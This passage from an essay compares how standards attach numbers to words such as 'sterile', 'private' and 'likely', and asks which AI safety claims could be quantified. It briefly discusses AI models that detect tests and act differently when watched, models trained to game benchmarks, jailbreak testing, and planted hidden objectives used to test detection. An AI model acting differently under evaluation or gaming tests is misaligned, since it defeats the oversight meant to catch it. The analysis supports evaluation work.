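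ISO 14021 is voluntary, but EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, puts a similar rule into consumer law. It treats "generic environmental claims" as always unfair unless the company can show recognized excellent environmental performance, such as meeting the EU Ecolabel criteria. The directive's preamble lists "eco-friendly", "green" and "biodegradable" as examples. A claim is no longer generic if the company explains it clearly and prominently in the same medium, so a company that prints "biodegradable" on a package has to explain the term on the package, not just on a web page.

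An equivalent rule for AI would have required Anthropic to state, next to the 1,000-hour figure in its Fable 5 announcement, that the bounty's participants had attacked a different model. It would also stop a company from calling a model "safe" in an advertisement and defining the word only in an appendix.

The directive also requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to publish a plan with measurable, dated targets, which an independent expert checks regularly. Tesla's argument that "capability" referred to later software would be hard to defend under a similar rule.

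Companies can get around a ban by finding new words. The EU's list of examples is open-ended for this reason, which leaves national authorities and courts to decide whether a new phrase is "similar". Buyers also learn nothing about a bottle when "eco-friendly" is removed from it, unless the company chooses to state something specific.

### What carries over to benchmarks

D5511 and D1692 were both reproducible, but they lacked construct validity for the claims that companies based on them. The common demand that AI benchmarks be reproducible is fair, but meeting it does not show that a benchmark supports the claims a company bases on it.

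Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 harmful requests in English, each sent as a single message, and a model refuses 990 and answers the other 1 percent. Suppose also that in use, 80 percent of harmful requests resemble those in the benchmark, while the other 20 percent come deep in long conversations, where the model refuses only 70 percent. The model then answers 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 percent of harmful requests, nearly seven times the benchmark rate. Rerunning the benchmark would not reveal this, because every laboratory would get the same 99 percent refusal rate. These numbers are invented, but the remedy in the FTC's orders applies to real ones. The company must either match the test to customary use or state the result with the test conditions attached and claim nothing beyond them.

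People who write benchmarks could help, as ASTM eventually did. They could report results as counts instead of labels such as "safe", and state the test's limits in the benchmark itself, including the conversation length past which nobody should extrapolate.

The comparison also holds for products built to pass the test, a problem that looks peculiar to AI. According to the Green Science Policy Institute, foam cannot meet the E84 requirement without flame retardants, so manufacturers add them. The institute's *New Study Health and Environmental Risk in Building Insulation* reports that the retardants bring no fire-safety benefit where the foam sits behind plasterboard or below ground. AI companies can likewise train a model to do well on a known benchmark with little effect on anything else.

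But foam, flames and landfill microbes don't behave differently because they are being tested, so a more realistic test gives a more reliable answer. For AI models that can tell tests from real use, realism helps only to the extent that the model fails to detect the difference. Attackers add a further difficulty, because they can read the published results and look for cases the tests left out.

Claims about how waste breaks down in landfills can also be checked without a simulation. From 1987 into the 1990s, archaeologists at the University of Arizona dug up American landfills and found newspapers that were still legible after decades. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to examine records of what it did for real users. These records show how the model behaves in customary use, including anything it would have avoided doing if it had recognized that it was being tested. However, they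 exist only after release, and the company decides who may read them.

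## "Sterile", "private" and "likely": words given numbers

Nobody can open a sealed scalpel, check that it is sterile and then use it in surgery. Manufacturers can still justify calling it sterile because a standard ties the word to a number and they have a sound way to calculate that number. Official bodies have also attached numbers to "private" and "likely", but with weaker support for the numbers or less control over how the words are used.

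### One surviving microbe in a million

"Sterile" literally means free of living microbes. The European standard *EN 556-1:2024* keeps that definition but lets manufacturers use the label for a device sterilized in its final packaging if the probability of a living microbe on it is at most one in a million. A probability of zero is unattainable because heat, gas and radiation kill microbes at a roughly exponential rate, which always leaves some chance of a survivor. Australia and China have also adopted the standard, according to BSI's *Designating of medical devices as sterile and the MDR*.

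Testing finished devices can't show that a manufacturer has met the one-in-a-million limit. A laboratory puts each device in nutrient broth and waits to see whether microbes grow, which ruins the device. If 20 devices from a batch show no growth, up to 14 percent of the batch could still be contaminated, at the usual 95 percent confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, the manufacturer would have to destroy three million devices without finding a microbe to show that it had met the limit.

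Manufacturers instead measure how fast the microbes die. Suppose each minute of steam kills 90 percent of the bacterial spores that are still alive. If a device starts with *N*₀ spores, the expected number after *t* minutes is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*)

A million spores on a device fall to 100,000 after one minute and to one after six. After 12 minutes, an average of a millionth of a spore is left per device, so about one device in a million still has a survivor. A device with ten times as many spores would need only one more minute to reach the same level.

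A laboratory can count survivors for about the first six of those 12 minutes. After that, almost none are left, so the second half of the calculation is extrapolation. The extrapolation would be wrong if a few spores were unusually tough. Suppose 100 of the million die half as fast, so that killing 90 percent of them takes two minutes. After six minutes, the expected number of survivors is 1.1 instead of 1, a difference no laboratory would notice. After 12 minutes, the expected number is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Manufacturers guard against this by testing their process with spores chosen for being hard to kill, usually in much larger numbers than a clean device would carry.

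The calculation also assumes that every device gets the full treatment. In 1972, several hospital patients in Plymouth, England, died after receiving contaminated infusions. Trapped air in a steam sterilizer had kept some of the bottles too cool.

For these reasons, a manufacturer shows compliance with *EN 556-1:2024* through records of a validated process rather than tests of the product. An inspector can check how the manufacturer established how quickly the process kills microbes, and whether a particular load reached the right temperature for long enough. The standard's introduction adds that sterility also depends on how many microbes the device picks up from the raw materials and the factory, so a good sterilizer isn't enough.

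Testing the product can still falsify the claim. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of finding a contaminated device among 20 is one in 50,000. One positive result would mean the label was almost certainly wrong, unless the laboratory had contaminated the sample.

Some products can't withstand enough heat or radiation to reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to one in a million. Their manufacturers may ask regulators to accept a higher chance and still let them call the products "sterile", an exception that patients are unlikely to know about.

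### "Private": a limit on what one record can reveal

Removing patients' names often isn't enough to make published hospital statistics private, though a hospital may promise that it is. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a database without names by matching gender, zip code and birth date against the voter list. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) uses her attack to explain why computer scientists wanted a stricter definition of privacy.

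Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits how much one person's data can change the published result. Let *M* be a procedure that adds random noise to its answers, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing your data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee: e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

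Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that you are in a clinic's database. After the clinic publishes its statistics, the insurer's estimate can rise to at most 2.7 percent if ε = 1, but to as much as 99.6 percent if ε = 10. A real attack may achieve much less, but the mathematical guarantee at ε = 10 provides almost no protection.

Stronger privacy makes the statistics less accurate. A standard way to protect a count is to add noise that stays within 3/ε of zero 95 percent of the time. With ε = 1, a count of 632 patients would usually come out between 629 and 635. With ε = 10, anyone could round the published figure to the nearest whole number and recover the true count more than 99 percent of the time.

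### How NIST teaches buyers to read the guarantee

NIST gives the example of a software vendor that promises nobody can re-identify a person in its customers' data, a claim buyers have to judge. In March 2025, NIST published its final guide for these buyers, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which made the wording of the 2023 draft more precise. In the draft, Near and Darais treat a privacy parameter, ε, of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, and at the higher values the protection depends on the situation and is sometimes not meaningful.

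Much of the draft explains how a correct ε can mislead, for example because of what the guarantee protects. Near and Darais call this the unit of privacy and consider it in many ways more important than ε. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to the same customer. A guarantee that covers single purchases hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but the published total may still reveal that the customer buys hundreds. A guarantee that covers everything a person bought would hide that too. Similarly, a guarantee that covers single taxi trips doesn't hide where a regular passenger lives.

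Repeated use of the data also weakens the protection. The values of ε add up, so ten reports from the same data, each at ε = 1, could have a combined ε of 10. If a vendor advertises the figure for one report, it applies only to that report.

Many products also use a looser version of the definition, which adds a second number, δ (delta), to permit rare failures. If a database covers *n* people, a procedure that publishes one random person's complete record can satisfy this version when δ exceeds 1/*n*. The draft therefore advises buyers to look for a very small δ. Vendors can also make ε look better by choosing a larger δ when they convert from another version of the definition. Near and Darais describe one guarantee that a vendor could report as either ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39.

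*(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for machine learning, this pair of numbers gives an incomplete and potentially misleading picture. It recommends mainly reporting Gaussian differential privacy, a version with a single parameter.

Other problems lie outside the formula. The guarantee doesn't protect you if a thief copies the raw data, or if the company publishes other statistics from the same data without noise. A programming mistake can also break it. It doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about you from facts about everyone else. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part.

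Someone with access to the software can refute a claimed ε by running the software many times with and without one record. If a result turns up 3,000 times in 100,000 runs with the record and 500 times in 100,000 runs without it, the ratio is 6. An ε of 1 allows a ratio of at most about 2.7, so the claimed ε can't be 1. Failing to find such a result proves little, so the claim rests mainly on a mathematical proof. The proof covers every possible dataset and every attacker, including attackers with information nobody anticipated, while red teaming can test only some of these cases.

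The word "private" is much less strictly defined than the mathematics behind it. NIST's guide is only advice, so a company can call its product "private" with an ε of 20, or with no ε at all. Near and Darais want a standard and certification so that people who can't follow the details would know which systems to trust.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies estimated that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The policy chief was shocked, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from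 20 to 80 percent, as Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

The officials had approved a sentence without agreeing on what it meant. Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned a range of odds to each of five phrases. They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and he dropped the idea of an official vocabulary.

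US intelligence agencies now have a scale that assigns probabilities to words such as "likely", in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has another, in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| Term | Kent | US intelligence | IPCC |
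|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | No separate step | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No separate step | 5–20% | 0–10% |

American intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", but climate scientists using the IPCC's scale would not. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". That is logical, but readers may reasonably assume that an author who wrote "likely" meant less than 90 percent.

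Both bodies distinguish the chance of an event from confidence in the evidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they can't write that they have "high confidence" an attack is "unlikely".

### Do readers follow the scale?

Readers mostly don't interpret words such as "likely" as officially defined unless the numbers are right beside the words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by such terms. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. Without any guide, the average overlap was 32 percent. A link to the official table raised it only to 39 percent, and fewer than half of the people offered the link clicked it. When the sentence included the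 numbers, as in "likely (55–80%)", the overlap was 66 percent.

This measure was harsh because it penalized people for giving a range narrower than the official one. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent, entirely within the official range, scored only 60 percent. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the data without that penalty and found higher scores but the same pattern: 51 percent with no guide, 60 percent with the table and 82 percent with the numbers in the text.

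Climate reports have a similar problem. According to Fordham Now, the vast majority of participants in an international study took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, when the panel means at least 90. This is discouraging for a company that defines "low risk" in an appendix, since most customers will use their own definition.

Even with a number attached, a single forecast is almost impossible to refute. If an analyst calls an attack "likely" and it never comes, the analyst can say that "likely" left a 20 to 45 percent chance of no attack. A long series of forecasts is easier to refute. If analysts call 100 unrelated events "likely" and only 40 happen, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a result that low would occur less than 1 percent of the time even if each event had a 55 percent probability. ODNI similarly explains that clear wording lets reviewers assess judgments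 for accuracy.

### What stands behind each number

| Word | What people measure or prove | What they infer | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile | How fast microbes die, and the conditions in each load | Survival at rates too low to count | Regulators and auditors, from the manufacturer's records |
| Private | A proof that the procedure satisfies the inequality | That the software, the unit of privacy and the data security match what buyers expect | Any expert with access, but no standard certification |
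| Likely | How often earlier forecasts came true, if anyone keeps score | That the next judgment will be as good | Reviewers inside the agencies, or the IPCC's review editors |

"Sterile" is the best model for a safety label, because the right to use the word depends on meeting a set number, shown by a set method. "Private" has stronger mathematics behind it, but buyers have to find out for themselves what it covers. The number behind "likely" is only an expert's opinion, but "likely" is still better than "serious possibility", because readers know what the opinion is and can compare it with events.

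### AI safety terms that could take a number now

Claims about how often something happens are the easiest to put numbers on. A company can already report the share of a fixed set of ransomware requests that its model answers, the share of coding sessions in which an agent deletes data without asking, or the share of planted harmful actions that human reviewers stop. Testers count these events directly, so they don't need a law of decay to estimate the rate. But the number of tests limits how low a rate they can show, and supporting a claim of "one in a million" would take three million sessions without the event.

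"Private" could be given a number, ε, if a developer added the right kind of noise during training. The developer could state, for example, that everything one customer wrote, taken together, influenced the trained model within a limit of ε = 2 (an invented value). It matters that the limit covers the customer rather than each message, because a per-message guarantee would do little for someone who mentioned the same illness in 200 messages. The figure would cover only the training data, so the model could still send a stranger the medical report that a user has just pasted in.

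A company could define each risk rating as a range of probabilities and say openly that the range is a judgment. But the existing scales are too coarse for catastrophes. The lowest step in ICD 203 starts at 1 percent, and the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1 percent, so Anthropic's "low" and "very low" could both fall within that one IPCC step. A company would need finer steps and a record of forecasts about smaller, more frequent incidents. A good record on those would be only modest evidence that its forecasts about catastrophes are accurate.

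### Terms without a law behind them

To put a number on resistance to all jailbreaks, a company would need something like the death rate of spores. Suppose testers find 100 jailbreaks in the first week, 10 in the second and one in the third, and the company fixes each of them. If the trend continued, the chance of finding one in the ninth week would be about one in a million. But the trend may show only that the testers are running out of ideas. The jailbreaks they are bad at finding are like the 100 tough spores, which barely affect the early counts but matter most later. Unlike spores, attackers also adapt to the defenses. A company could measure how one automated attack improves with more attempts and extrapolate that curve a little way, but the result would hold only for that attack.

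"No hidden objective" is harder to put a number on, because researchers haven't agreed on what to count. They can plant hidden aims in copies of a model, much as manufacturers put test spores in a sterilizer. But manufacturers know that their test spores are harder to kill than ordinary microbes, while nobody knows whether planted aims are harder to find than accidental ones.

Security against the most capable states also lacks such a law, and it has no reliable count of thefts to start from, because thefts may go unnoticed.

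When the processes behind something are poorly known or impossible to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to give neither a probability nor a level of confidence. Instead, authors should report how much evidence there is ("limited", "medium" or "robust") and how far experts agree ("low", "medium" or "high"), and explain why. An AI company could follow the same rule and report limited evidence and low agreement among experts on whether its model has aims of its own. Outsiders could check that statement by reading the evidence and asking the experts.
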